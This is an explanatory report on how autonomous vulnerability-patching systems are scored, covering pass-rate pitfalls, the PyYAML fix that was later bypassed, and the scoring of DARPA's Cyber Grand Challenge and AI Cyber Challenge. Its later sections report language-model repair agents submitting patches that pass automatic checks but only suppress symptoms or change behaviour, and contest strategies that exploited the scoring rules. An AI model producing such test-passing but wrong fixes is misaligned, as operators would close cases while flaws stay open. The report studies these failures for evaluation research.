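# Measuring autonomous vulnerability remediation beyond pass rates

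## What autonomous patching involves and what a pass rate counts

In autonomous vulnerability remediation, a system writes a fix for a security flaw, and may also deploy it, without a person deciding each step. Most current systems give a large language model tools for reading, editing and running code. Researchers usually score these systems by pass rate, the share of flaws for which the fix passes a chosen test. An operator considering whether to let such a system change live software needs to know much more than its pass rate.

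### From a report to a repaired service

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner never meant to allow, such as reading another user's data or running their own code on the machine. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. Suppose a photo-sharing site resizes uploads with an open-source image library, and the library writes past the end of a block of memory when it reads a certain malformed file. Someone may well find this flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and waiting for it to fail. Many memory errors cause no visible crash, so testers compile the library with a sanitizer, which adds code that halts the program at the bad memory access and prints the location. The malformed file that sets off the sanitizer is a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input or program that triggers the flaw. Many papers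 call it a proof of concept, or PoC. It is weaker evidence than an exploit, because crashing the resizer does not by itself give anyone control of the server.

The system first reproduces the reported failure by building the affected version, running the malformed file and checking that the same failure appears. It then locates the cause, which may be some distance from the crash, for instance in the code that accepted a false image width from the file's header. It writes a patch, builds the patched library and tests it. *PatchIsland* (2026), which presents a system that coordinates several repair agents, divides validation into compiling the program, running the trigger again and checking that the original functions still work. For the last check, systems rely on regression tests, which are tests already in the project that check existing functions.

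At this point the photo site is just as vulnerable as before. A maintainer of the library still has to review and merge the patch, the project has to publish a release, and the site's operators have to deploy it. The operators then monitor error rates and response times, and undo the change if the new version causes problems.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how bugs in operating-system kernels get fixed, divides this path into discovery, triage, patch generation, patch validation and integration (review, merging and shipping). The review also grades how automated the work is. Continuous fuzzing of kernels already runs in production without human involvement. Current language-model repair agents rank lower because they can handle a given bug automatically, but only offline, one bug at a time or as prototypes. These grades cover only kernels, and AI patching programmes were in use elsewhere by 2026.

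Most benchmarks end at the test stage. The benchmark *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes vulnerability repair as a workflow of localisation, generation and validation, with no later stage. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets. Ten include a way to run the code, and all ten score a patch by a proof of vulnerability, by tests, or by both. The other three are collections of records with no way to run code. Stopping at tests is attractive because they take few resources to run and two laboratories can get the same result from them, whereas review takes a maintainer's time and deployment requires a live service that somebody is willing to risk.

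### The fraction

A benchmark runs its cases through a harness, the software that gives an agent its task and tools, runs it and scores the result. In the typical set-up that Le and colleagues describe, the agent receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project from before the fix, sometimes with a proof of vulnerability or instructions for building the code. It works until it declares itself finished or exhausts its budget. The harness then applies the oracle, the check that decides whether the patch counts as a success. The score is a fraction:

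pass rate = (cases in which the patch satisfies the oracle) ÷ (cases that the evaluator counts)

The evaluator chooses both the numerator and the denominator of a pass rate. In an invented example, a system receives 100 flaws and returns patches for 80 of them. Seventy of the patches build and stop the proof of vulnerability, 66 of those 70 also pass the regression tests, and 40 of those 66 also pass a maintainers' test, which the project's developers added with their own fix. The pass rate is 70%, 66% or 40%, depending on which tests the evaluator requires. Current benchmarks differ in these requirements. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepts a repair only if the original exploit fails against the patched program, on the grounds that a minimal trigger does not show whether an attack would still work.

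Smaller decisions also affect the numerator. Le and colleagues run each proof of vulnerability ten times and reject the patch if any run ends in a crash related to the flaw. They do this because some flaws, such as those that depend on the timing of parallel operations, cause a crash only on some runs. With a single run, a useless patch could pass by luck. An evaluator must also decide how many patches a system may submit for each flaw, and whether one success among them is enough.

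Dropping the 20 flaws for which the hypothetical system returned no patch from the denominator raises its pass rate from 70% to 87.5%. Dropping some of them may be justified, if the harness broke or time ran out. But the system may have been right to leave others to a person, and a pass rate handles those badly either way, because counting them treats a sound refusal as a failed attempt and excluding them would let a system raise its pass rate by refusing everything difficult.

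Benchmark builders settle much of a pass rate's denominator before any system runs. Wang and colleagues started from 449 CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An automated search found pages with apparently runnable exploit code for 109, and the finished benchmark holds 23, about 5% of the original list. Le and colleagues took only projects that build and test in under half an hour, left out flaws whose official fix came without a meaningful new test, and required the official fix itself to pass every check. They ended with 112 cases and say that these probably over-represent well-maintained projects and bugs that are easy to reproduce. The filters all have practical reasons, but the resulting percentage describes flaws with a working attack or a quick test suite, and an operator's backlog will contain plenty with neither. *Patch correctness in automated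 program repair* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the denominator at every filter, a count for each outcome, and the runs they skipped or could not resolve. Readers could then at least recalculate the pass rate under different counting rules.

### Plausible and correct patches

Program repair researchers have long distinguished plausible patches from correct ones. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) calls a patch plausible if it passes every test in a given suite, though it may still fail a test outside that suite, and correct if manual analysis finds it so. A plausible patch can be incorrect because almost no software has a complete formal specification, so a repair system works from a partial one made up of tests, assertions and known vulnerabilities. The crudest patches of this kind remove functionality. For example, a patch that made the image library refuse every file of the affected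 format would stop the malformed file, and it would pass every test if no regression test loaded that format.

A pass rate therefore counts plausible patches. If the tests and the harness are sound, every correct patch is also plausible, so the pass rate is at least as high as the share of correct patches, but nobody can tell how much higher from the pass rate alone.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) showed how large the gap between plausible and correct patches could be. It re-examined patches from GenProg, a system that searched for patches by an evolutionary method and that its developers had reported to fix 55 of 105 bugs (52%). For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches produced the right outputs even on the inputs meant to validate them. Some of the acceptance scripts had checked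 only whether the program ended normally, with exit code 0, and had ignored what it printed. That left 18 of the 105 bugs (17%) with a plausible patch, and GenProg had correctly repaired 2 (2%). The total of 105 was also doubtful, since 36 of the "bugs" were deliberate changes of function with nothing to repair. GenProg often produced several patches for one bug, and 104 of its 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Patches from GenProg and two similar systems also introduced integer and buffer overflows, which are themselves security flaws. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it matched or beat GenProg, with plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for 3. When they reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong, with repaired scripts and better tests, it produced no patches.

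Most of GenProg's wrong patches failed close inspection. A harder case is a patch that competent people inspect and accept, as happened with the Python library PyYAML. People wrote both of its fixes. PyYAML reads YAML, a text format common in configuration files, and a YAML file can carry tags that tell the library to build Python objects. In March 2020, ret2libc (2020) explained in *Prevents arbitrary code execution during python/object/new constructor* how an attacker could abuse this in FullLoader, one of the library's loading modes. ret2libc is the GitHub handle of Riccardo Schirone, who had also reported the flaw. After building an object, FullLoader set its attributes from the file and then performed further operations, including a call to a method named `extend`. A hostile file could supply its own `extend`, and FullLoader would call it.

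Schirone's patch was a blacklist that made FullLoader refuse any attribute named `extend` and any whose name begins and ends with double underscores. He added tests after a reader of the proposal suggested them. The main test, in the code of *Prevents arbitrary code execution during python/object/new constructor*, uses a five-line file that sets attributes named `extend` and `__test__`, and it passes if FullLoader raises an error. It did not check whether a file that avoided the blacklisted names could still run code. A PyYAML maintainer requested changes and approved the patch once they were made. On 18 March, in *PyYAML-5.3.1*, Müller (2020) announced the release containing the patch as a security fix for CVE-2020-1747.

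Four months later, Suckevicz (2020), in *CVE-2020-14343 PyYAML*, recorded at the software company Red Hat that the fix was insufficient. Schirone himself explained a few days later that an attacker could bypass the blacklist by carefully nesting objects. The flaw received a new number. *CVE-2020-14343 Detail*, the entry in the United States government's vulnerability database (NVD), attributes it to the incomplete earlier fix and lists every version before 5.4 as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. Version 5.4 came out on 19 January 2021, ten months after the release that was announced as solving the problem. In it, the developers removed the dangerous object-building tags from FullLoader altogether instead of blacklisting names.

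The blacklist was a fragile fix: it blocked a known route to the flaw but left the flaw in place. An oracle that replayed the attack from March and ran the project's tests would very probably have passed it. Anyone who built a benchmark case from CVE-2020-1747 that spring would have taken the blacklist as the official answer and scored other patches against it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that a benchmark of historical bugs has a developer's fix to compare with, but a system patching an open flaw has none and needs a substitute, such as an explicit contract or a maintainer's review. The PyYAML case suggests caution about the substitute too, since the blacklist got through review.

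### Measures that need the later stages

Residual exploitability is the extent to which the original flaw can still be exploited after the fix, by the known attack or another. Evaluators can look for it at the test stage by trying variants of the attack, but they can only try those they think of. For *Fully loaded*, Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, ran known attacks against successive PyYAML versions. It found FullLoader's functions safe against all of them after version 5.4, but added that unknown attacks might remain.

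Service regression is a loss of function, correctness, speed or availability caused by a fix. Regression tests catch some of it before release, and monitoring reveals the rest once real users send inputs. PyYAML 5.4 included a deliberate regression of this kind. According to the release notice, files with the removed tags now needed the library's unsafe loader or a custom loader that explicitly allowed those tags.

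Rollback means withdrawing a deployed change and returning to the earlier state, so it can't be observed before the deployment stage. Evaluations should also record recovery time, which runs from the start of a failure until the service works again and can be much longer than the rollback.

Escalation means handing a case to a person instead of acting on it. An agent might escalate at any stage, from when it cannot reproduce a report to when a deployed patch starts to slow the service. A benchmark can measure escalation only if its harness gives the agent a way to hand over a case and records when the agent uses it.

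## The Cyber Grand Challenge: charging for lost function and speed

The Cyber Grand Challenge penalized any patch that made a service slower or broke its functions. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the contest from 2014 to 2016 for systems that could find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove the flaws existed and repair them without human help. More than 100 teams entered. At the qualifying event on 3 June 2015, each system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. The top seven teams advanced to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Over 96 rounds, each team's system defended its own copies of the same services and attacked the other teams' copies.

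DARPA commissioned the programs for the contest. Each was a small network service with at least one deliberate flaw that ran on DECREE, an operating system also built for the contest. The competing systems received the compiled programs without source code. For each program, a system could submit a replacement and a proof of vulnerability against the original.

### Why security alone was not enough

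Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who helped to design the scoring, point out in *House Rules* that it is very easy to write a perfectly secure program, because the program only has to do nothing. Shutting down a service stops every attack on it, so a contest that scored only security would have rewarded patches that remove function, like Kali's.

The designers set four criteria for a scoring rule. It had to be fair, meaning it could penalise what a replacement did, such as using too much memory, but could not favour one method of producing it. It also had to resist collusion between teams and be relevant to the real world. They included speed for relevance, because many security products had failed to find users after slowing software down. Finally, a machine had to be able to compute the score, because there were far too many submissions for human judges.

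Collusion was a serious worry because anyone could enter the qualifying event online. A team could have registered fake rivals to submit attacks it already knew how to block, which would have raised its security score without making anything safer. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) describes several such schemes. In one, a system submits thousands of inputs that all overflow the same block of memory and claims credit for each. The organisers could not tell these apart from proofs of distinct flaws without subjective judgement, so they accepted one proof per program.

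### Availability, security and evaluation

Both events used the same formula for each program:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for function and one for performance. The function score depended on the share of tests that the replacement passed. Each program's author had to supply a generator that could produce thousands of tests, each with the logic for checking responses. In the qualifying event, DARPA promised to run at least 1,000 of these tests against every replacement.

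The performance score depended on the worst of three overheads, meaning increases over a baseline version of the program:

overhead = the largest of (memory overhead, execution-time overhead, 0.25 × file-size overhead)

In the qualifying event, an overhead of up to 10% did not reduce the availability score, and an overhead of 100% or more reduced it to zero. Between those points, the score fell faster than a straight line would. Because of the weighting, the file could grow by 40% before any penalty applied. The designers scored function on a similar curve, so a replacement that passed 90% of its tests scored less than 0.9.

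The other two terms, and some details of availability, changed between the events:

| | Qualifying event | Final, in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Overheads measured | Memory, execution time, file size | The same, plus wall-clock time |
| Overhead allowed free | 10% | 5% |
| Charge for replacing a program | None | Availability of 0 for one round |
| Security | 0 if the replacement stopped none of the organisers' proofs; otherwise 1 + ½ × (share of those proofs stopped + 1 if no rival's proof worked) | 2 if no rival's proof worked; otherwise 1 |
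| Evaluation | 2 if the system proved a flaw in the original; otherwise 1 | 1 + the share of rivals it successfully attacked |

Wall-clock time is the time spent waiting for a response. The designers added it because finalists could also install network filters, which inspected traffic before it reached a program and could delay it. They lowered the penalty-free allowance to match what industry expected of security products. The round of downtime let rivals inspect each replacement and imitated the disruption of taking a real service offline.

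### A worked score

In an invented example from the qualifying event, a system repairs a small image server by adding a check before every write to memory. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, the official walk-through for teams, gives formulas for turning raw measurements into overheads. Over the same 1,000 tests, the baseline uses 2.0 seconds of processor time and the replacement uses 2.6:

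execution-time overhead = 2.6 ÷ 2.0 − 1 = 30%

The memory formula averages two ratios, one for peak memory and one for minor page faults, which are roughly the occasions when a program touches a new page of memory. Suppose the first rises by 10% and the second by 20%:

memory overhead = ½ × (1.10 + 1.20) − 1 = 15%

The file grows from 100 to 180 kilobytes, an overhead of 80%, which the weighting reduces to 20%. Execution time has the largest of the three weighted overheads, at 30%, so it determines the performance score. The example assumes a score of 0.5, because the real curve was harsher than a straight line from 1 at 10% overhead to 0 at 100%, which would give 0.78. The replacement passes every test, so its function score is 1 and its availability is 0.5.

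The replacement stops all the organisers' proofs, but one rival finds a working attack, so security is 1 + ½ × (1 + 0) = 1.5. The system also proved the original flaw, so evaluation is 2. The score is 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5, out of a possible 4. A lighter check that kept the overhead under 10% would have raised the repair's score to 3.

If the check doubled the processor time, availability would be 0 and so would the score. Adding the three terms instead would give 0 + 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 out of a possible 5, or 70%, for a service too slow to use. Because the terms are multiplied, a system can't make up for a failed term by doing well on the others. The rule for availability is more lenient, because it counts only the lower of the function and speed scores. A replacement that already scores 0.5 for speed can lose function without further penalty until its function score also falls to 0.5.

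In the final, the security and evaluation scores never fell below 1, so only lost availability could reduce a round's score to zero. Without any points for attacks, a service that ran perfectly while a rival exploited it earned 1, but a secure service with an availability of 0.4 earned 0.8. The designers had penalized an outage more heavily than a break-in. That may suit a public information page, but a company holding medical records would probably want the reverse.

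### A high pass rate and ninth place

One system in the qualifying event had a good pass rate but a poor score. Built by the security company Trail of Bits, it patched 94 of the 131 programs, or 72%. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), 56 of those 94 kept all their function, 30 kept some of it and 8 no longer worked. In the official measurements, median overhead was 76% for the processor and 28% for memory. The system scored 21.36 of the 524 available points, about 4%, and finished ninth, two places short of the final.

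The slowness came largely from the company's method. Its system translated each program into an intermediate language, added a check to every memory access it could not prove safe, and translated the result back. A narrower method, which guarded only the area around a known bug, ran slightly faster. The company chose the broader method because it also closed flaws its system had not found.

Trail of Bits did not know how slow its patches were. By its own measurements, the system had scored 106, enough for second place. Those measurements suggested that memory was the main problem, so the engineers reduced memory use by using more processor time, which made the official result worse. DARPA had kept its measuring code secret because it feared teams would game it, and offered two practice events instead. Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after the second event. Price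 and colleagues later concluded that the secrecy had caused too much ambiguity and led some competitors to model the performance measures incorrectly.

### How the finalists played

The designers expected finalists to move work into the network filters, so they measured wall-clock time to discourage it. This deterred all but two teams from using filters, and the few filters in use were very simple. Team Shellphish (2017), whose system came third, explain in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that nobody could measure a filter's overhead before the game, and that a filter on one service turned out to slow others. They also did not know how steeply the penalty would rise beyond the free 5%.

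One team tried to lower its rivals' scores through the availability term. Its attacks stole the data that earned it points, then sent the victim's program into an infinite loop. The loop consumed processor time on a machine that ran all of the victim's services, so unrelated services could lose availability too. Price and colleagues did not check whether this measurably reduced rivals' scores, but they thought it could work because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services by installing faulty replacements.

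The penalty for downtime also made teams reluctant to patch, often with good reason under the scoring rules. Excluding points for attacks, an untouched program earned 2 points in a round when nobody exploited it and 1 when somebody did. A replacement earned nothing in its first round and then, if it resisted every attack, twice its availability in each later round. For a program that rivals exploited in every round, a perfect patch matched the untouched version's total after two rounds and passed it in the third. A patch with an availability of 0.75 matched it after three rounds, and one with an availability of 0.5 or less never did. For a program that nobody exploited, patching could only lose points.

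Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 programs in the final vulnerable, so Price and colleagues judge that waiting for a successful attack before patching would have scored better than patching in advance. Few systems managed this well. One system replaced programs only after an attack, but ignored reports that some replacements had zero availability, because its developers had removed the relevant code at the last minute. Another replaced nearly everything in advance and restored the original whenever availability looked poor. This automated rollback sometimes withdrew good replacements because a different service was using too much of the shared processor.

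In *the only winning move*, a security researcher writing as fuzyll (2016) used the published round-by-round data to calculate that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points. That would have beaten five of the seven finalists and taken third place, worth $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 even though it stopped acting for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. The figure for doing nothing may be too high because it counts only attacks that succeeded against at least one finalist, and an attack that failed against every patched program might have worked on an unpatched one.

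The same data imply that an idle system would have earned 284,400 points if nobody had exploited its programs. A system that blocked every attack but made none of its own would have needed an average availability of about 91%, with each round of downtime counted as zero, to match an idle system under the actual attacks. Some finalists fell far below that at times. In one round with 15 programs in play, a finalist earned 744 points. Full availability would have earned it 1,500 even if rivals had exploited all 15, so programs that were down, broken or slow must have caused much of the loss.

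Opinions differ on whether the scoring rule was at fault. fuzyll considered the design sound and took the result as a sign of how immature the systems were. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to score cyber defence, allows that automated patching may have damaged availability too much to be viable yet, but also concludes that compressing security into one number can encourage undesirable behaviour. A narrower change, keeping the organisers' own attacks from the qualifying event, would have removed much of this problem. In that event, an untouched program scored zero because the organisers attacked it with their own proofs. They stopped doing so in the final because they expected those proofs to fail once teams had changed the programs.

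The final's security term depended on how well six rivals could find flaws within a single day, whereas real flaws can stay open for years and anyone may look for them. The term was also a weak measure of how exploitable a program remained, because a program with an undiscovered back door still received the full security score. Several teams planted back doors in their own replacements to punish any rival that copied them.

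### Overheads on small programs

The designers hoped that penalties for overhead would push teams to correct individual flaws instead of wrapping whole programs in general protections, but archived measurements from the final suggest that the penalties did not have this effect. Price and colleagues compared the replacement programs with the reference programs and found that many used significantly less memory or processor time, despite their added defences.

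The savings came from removing padding. Many of the programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could have reduced availability to zero, so the organisers had enlarged them with an embedded PDF file and a calculation that ran over its contents. The services needed neither, and teams could discover this before the final, remove the padding and use the savings for general protections. They could then add considerable overhead to the working part of a program and still appear to have made it faster.

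Larger programs should suffer less from this problem, since one page of memory is a trivial share of what a normal web service uses. Measurement noise is harder to avoid. The organisers got repeatable wall-clock measurements only after they controlled every source of randomness in the game, moved their infrastructure to a different operating system and tuned it carefully. Team Shellphish reported that performance measurements for identical, unpatched programs still varied significantly between teams. Price and colleagues advise against using wall-clock time at all. An operator can't easily follow that advice, because customers experience the full wait, and processor time leaves out time spent waiting for a database or another machine.

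### What real services lack

The function score relied on a large supply of generated test interactions, which very few real projects have. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account by members of the runner-up team, says that each author's generator had to be able to produce millions of sample interactions. DARPA could require this because it commissioned the software. Ordinary projects have only the regression tests their developers had time to write.

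An operator could instead replay recorded requests to the patched service and compare the responses with the old ones, but replay can fail even when the program is unchanged. GrammaTech's team ran into this problem when they reused recorded traffic to search for flaws. One practice program issued a random code at login and expected the user to send it back. On replay, the program issued a new code, the recording sent the old one, and every later request failed. A naive comparison would report this as a serious regression. The team wrote software that guessed which parts of a recording were such codes and substituted the new values. A service that stores data between connections, which DECREE programs did not do, has a similar problem because its correct responses depend on everything users did earlier.

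The performance score transfers more easily, provided that there is a sensible baseline. According to DARPA's walk-through, officials compared each replacement with the program author's patched version, so a system did not lose points for overhead that the author's repair also needed. In benchmarks built from historical bugs, the developer's fix could serve as the baseline. Some benchmarks for making code faster already use this kind of comparison. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that one of them, GSO, counts a patch as a success only if it is correct and its speedup at least matches that of the official patch. A repair benchmark could require a patch's performance to stay within, say, 5% of the developer's fix. For a newly found flaw, the only baseline is the vulnerable version, which may be faster because it lacks a necessary check.

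Few evaluators of security patches have adopted the idea. Even DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, did not score performance, as the formula in *ATLANTIS* (2025) shows.

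## The AI Cyber Challenge: variant attacks and a penalty for wrong patches

In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a patch earned points only if it stopped every attack that the contestants and organisers had collected against a flaw. DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in Las Vegas in August 2025.

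Each finalist had built a system that combined large language models with older tools such as fuzzers. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The systems received source code from real C and Java projects, including the data-transfer tool curl and the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers had inserted flaws into copies of these projects, mostly modelled on historical bugs, but systems could also score for real flaws they found. Each system had 12 hours to search a whole project or 6 hours to examine a single set of changes.

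*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic analysis of the contest. It is based on the competition database and the code of all seven systems. Contributors include staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest, and members of Team Atlanta, which won it.

### Stopping every known attack

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers applied each patch to the original code, built the result and ran functionality tests, which could include their own tests as well as the project's public ones. After the deadline they ran the attacks, and then people reviewed the patches. DARPA also ruled out unrealistic repairs. For example, a team could not fix a double-free error, in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice, by deleting every call that releases memory.

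The attacks were proofs of vulnerability that crashed the project through a fuzz target, a small program that passes raw data to part of the project's code. DARPA called two proofs variants if they triggered the same flaw. In the guide's example, four teams submit seven proofs and the organisers add three. Five of the ten trigger one flaw, so a patch for that flaw has to stop all five.

This is stricter than replaying one proof, because a single proof tests only one route to the flaw. In the photo-site example, a patch might reject the false image width in the known malformed file, but another team's file could reach the same unsafe write with a false height. The system that wrote the patch had no access to its rivals' files, so it could not tailor the patch to them. *Two-year Recap*, an account of the contest by the finalist lkmidas, notes that a patch could stop all of a team's own proofs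 and still fail on another team's. The rule would have caught PyYAML's blacklist if someone had submitted the nested-object attack.

Team Atlanta's figures in *ATLANTIS* suggest how much the later checks mattered. Its system worked on 43 flaws and submitted plausible patches for 42 of them, a pass rate of 98%. The organisers awarded points for 31, or 72% of the 43 flaws. The other 11 patches may have failed against a rival's attack, an unseen functionality test or the manual review.

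The rule's strictness for a given flaw depended on the attacks in the pool. In DARPA's illustration, one flaw has a single proof, from one team, so a patch for it faces no stricter a test than in an ordinary benchmark. A large pool can also lack variety. Lacrosse, one finalist's system, produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. Grouping the proofs by flaw was also difficult. lkmidas reports that his team tried the organisers' method of comparing crashes and also a language model, and that both sometimes merged bugs with different causes. If the organisers made the same mistake, a correct patch for one bug would have failed on a proof of the other. DARPA combined several methods, including patches prepared in advance, which should have reduced this risk.

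Researchers who reuse the contest's flaws don't always judge patches the way the contest did. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses a set of Java flaws from the contest but accepts any patch that stops the one supplied proof of vulnerability and passes the functionality tests. Its success rates are therefore not comparable with those from the contest's final.

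### Points for speed and accuracy

A proof of vulnerability was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both lost value as the deadline approached:

patch value = 6 × time multiplier

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

A patch submitted at the start of a challenge earned 6 points, one submitted halfway through earned 4.5, and one submitted at the deadline earned 3. Systems could also earn points by judging whether a bug report was genuine and by linking a patch to the proof it stopped. DARPA added up the points in each challenge and multiplied the total by an accuracy multiplier:

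accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. A patch counted as inaccurate if it did not build or did not fully fix any known flaw. Redundant patches also counted as inaccurate, because the organisers credited only the smallest set of patches that fixed everything the system had fixed.

Suppose a system proves a flaw at the start of a challenge, patches it and correctly links the two. It earns 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the link, or 12 in all. It also submits two wrong patches for other flaws. With three accurate submissions and two inaccurate ones, r is 0.6:

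accuracy multiplier = 1 − 0.4⁴ = 1 − 0.0256 = 0.974

The score falls from 12 to 11.69, so the two errors together cost under 3%. In a six-hour challenge, the system would have lost as much by starting 18 minutes late. The penalty became severe only when most submissions were wrong:

| Share of accurate submissions (r) | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 13% |
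| 25% | 32% |

With these numbers, it was worth submitting patches that were very unlikely to be right. If the system in the example had made no errors yet, another patch with 6 points at stake would have been worth submitting with a 1% chance of being right. After two errors, the chance needed to be about 7%. In a challenge where the system had no points, wrong patches didn't lower its score, because the penalty multiplied a score of zero.

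According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wanted to reward what helped a project's developers and penalise what burdened them, while tolerating enough errors for teams to try new techniques. A mild penalty is defensible if a developer reads every patch before merging it, because a wrong patch then only wastes some reading time. But few developers would keep reading for long if only one patch in four was good.

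The multiplier is a poor measure of the harm a wrong patch can do when it goes straight into a live service. The contest applied the same penalty to a patch that did not build, a redundant patch and a patch that left the flaw open. An operator would catch the patch that did not build before deployment and might lose nothing from the redundant one. The patch that left the flaw open could do serious harm, because staff would close the case while attackers could still get in. Correct patches elsewhere in the same project would not reduce that harm, although they reduced the penalty in the contest. A wrong patch subtracted points directly only if the system had linked it to a proof, and DARPA's formula capped that deduction at 1 point.

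The scoring may also have discouraged broad repairs. A patch that fixed five related flaws earned the same 6 points as a patch that fixed one, while five separate patches could earn 30. This happened in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, where the organisers had planted the same overflow in five places in one long function. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired every instance together, including ones they had no proof for. A maintainer might well prefer a single patch to five separate ones.

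### Broken functions and slow patches

A patch that built but failed the functionality tests earned no points, although it did not count as inaccurate. DARPA reasoned that developers normally submit a change, see which automated tests fail and revise it, so a failed test is an ordinary step in the work. It added that a system might be unable to run the tests, because the organisers did not always supply a way to do so.

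Both reasons make sense for a patch that waits in a queue until the tests pass. But systems could ask the organisers for the result and resubmit, losing only time. A system could therefore break the software repeatedly and still finish with perfect accuracy. Its accuracy figure would not measure how often a first attempt caused a service regression, which matters most where a project has few tests to catch the damage. Repeated attempts against the same tests can also produce plausible but incorrect patches, like GenProg's.

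Unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge, the AI Cyber Challenge did not score a patch's effect on performance, but DARPA said it was considering unscored recognition for patches with little effect on speed. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, listed 14 accolades for the finalists in his slides from the award announcement, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They recognized achievements such as spending the least money per patched flaw and scoring within five minutes of receiving a task, but none was for a patch's effect on performance.

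### Sixty-three flaws, 54 found and 43 patched

Published totals for the final vary. The contest had 53 challenge projects, each a particular version of a piece of software. Five had no fuzz target and did not count towards the score, which leaves the 48 that Zhang and colleagues analyse. Carney put the number of inserted flaws at 70, but the organisers later reviewed the figure and reduced it to 63, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

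Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Carney's slides give 77% and 61% because they divide by 70. One sentence in DARPA's announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams had identified, but 43 of 54 is 80%. DARPA also compares the 68% with 25% at the 2024 semifinal, where teams had much smaller budgets and the organisers tested each patch against a single proof. The comparison therefore reflects larger budgets and a stricter oracle as well as better systems.

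The total of 43 counts every flaw that at least one system patched, but an operator would normally run only one. Team Atlanta had the most successful patches, with 31. Some may have repaired real flaws instead of inserted ones, so the best single system patched at most 49% of the 63 inserted flaws.

Some of the inserted flaws were also easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues ran two patching agents, one of them a component of Team Atlanta's system, on the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Together the agents correctly patched 36. Many of these needed only a textbook repair such as a bounds check, and a few were artificial back doors that an agent could simply delete.

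The finalists patched 27 of the same 36 flaws, including 16 that neither agent had patched. They missed the other nine mainly for practical reasons, such as not finding the flaw or running short of time. Team Atlanta, for example, allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building the network analyser Wireshark took most of that.

### Wrong patches that passed

The two laboratory agents also produced many patches that passed every automatic check but that human reviewers found to be wrong. Reviewers rejected 20 of the first agent's 53 passing patches (38%) and 26 of the second agent's 57 (46%). Of all 63 flaws, the first agent produced passing patches for 84% and correct patches for 52%. The second agent had a higher pass rate (90%) but repaired slightly fewer flaws correctly (49%).

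Some rejected patches only suppressed the symptom. Several flaws sent a program into an infinite loop, and the agents often capped the number of iterations without repairing the loop itself. Other patches were incomplete, such as one that tightened an XML parser's settings but omitted a critical setting.

Another group of patches stopped the crash but changed what the software did. In libavif, an image library, a patch produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures because it mishandled neighbouring pixels. In Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, a patch was supposed to check that links inside an archive did not point outside the destination folder. It also rewrote relative links as absolute ones, so they could break if a user later moved the folder. The functionality tests covered neither behaviour. Some patches added new bugs, including a memory leak in systemd, which manages services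 on many Linux machines.

Zhang and colleagues found the same kinds of error in the finalists' patches, though mostly at lower rates. *PatchBench* (2026) later retested the systems built by Team Atlanta and by Theori, the company that finished third, on a different benchmark. The benchmark checks, among other things, whether a patched program still ends in the expected state after processing harmless inputs. Without that check, the share of flaws counted as solved rose by 9.9 percentage points for Team Atlanta's system and by 4.7 for Theori's.

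### Caution and volume

Some finalists submitted patches much more freely than others. The table uses the counts in Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of accurate patches are calculated from their percentages. The points for patches are shown after the accuracy penalty, which depended on all of a team's submissions.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Share accurate | Points for patches | Accuracy penalty |
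|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 84% | 171.0 | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79% | 100.9 | 0.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 32% | 101.6 | 7.2% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23% | 68.8 | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | 54.3 | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75% | 14.2 | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33% | 4.9 | 10.7% |

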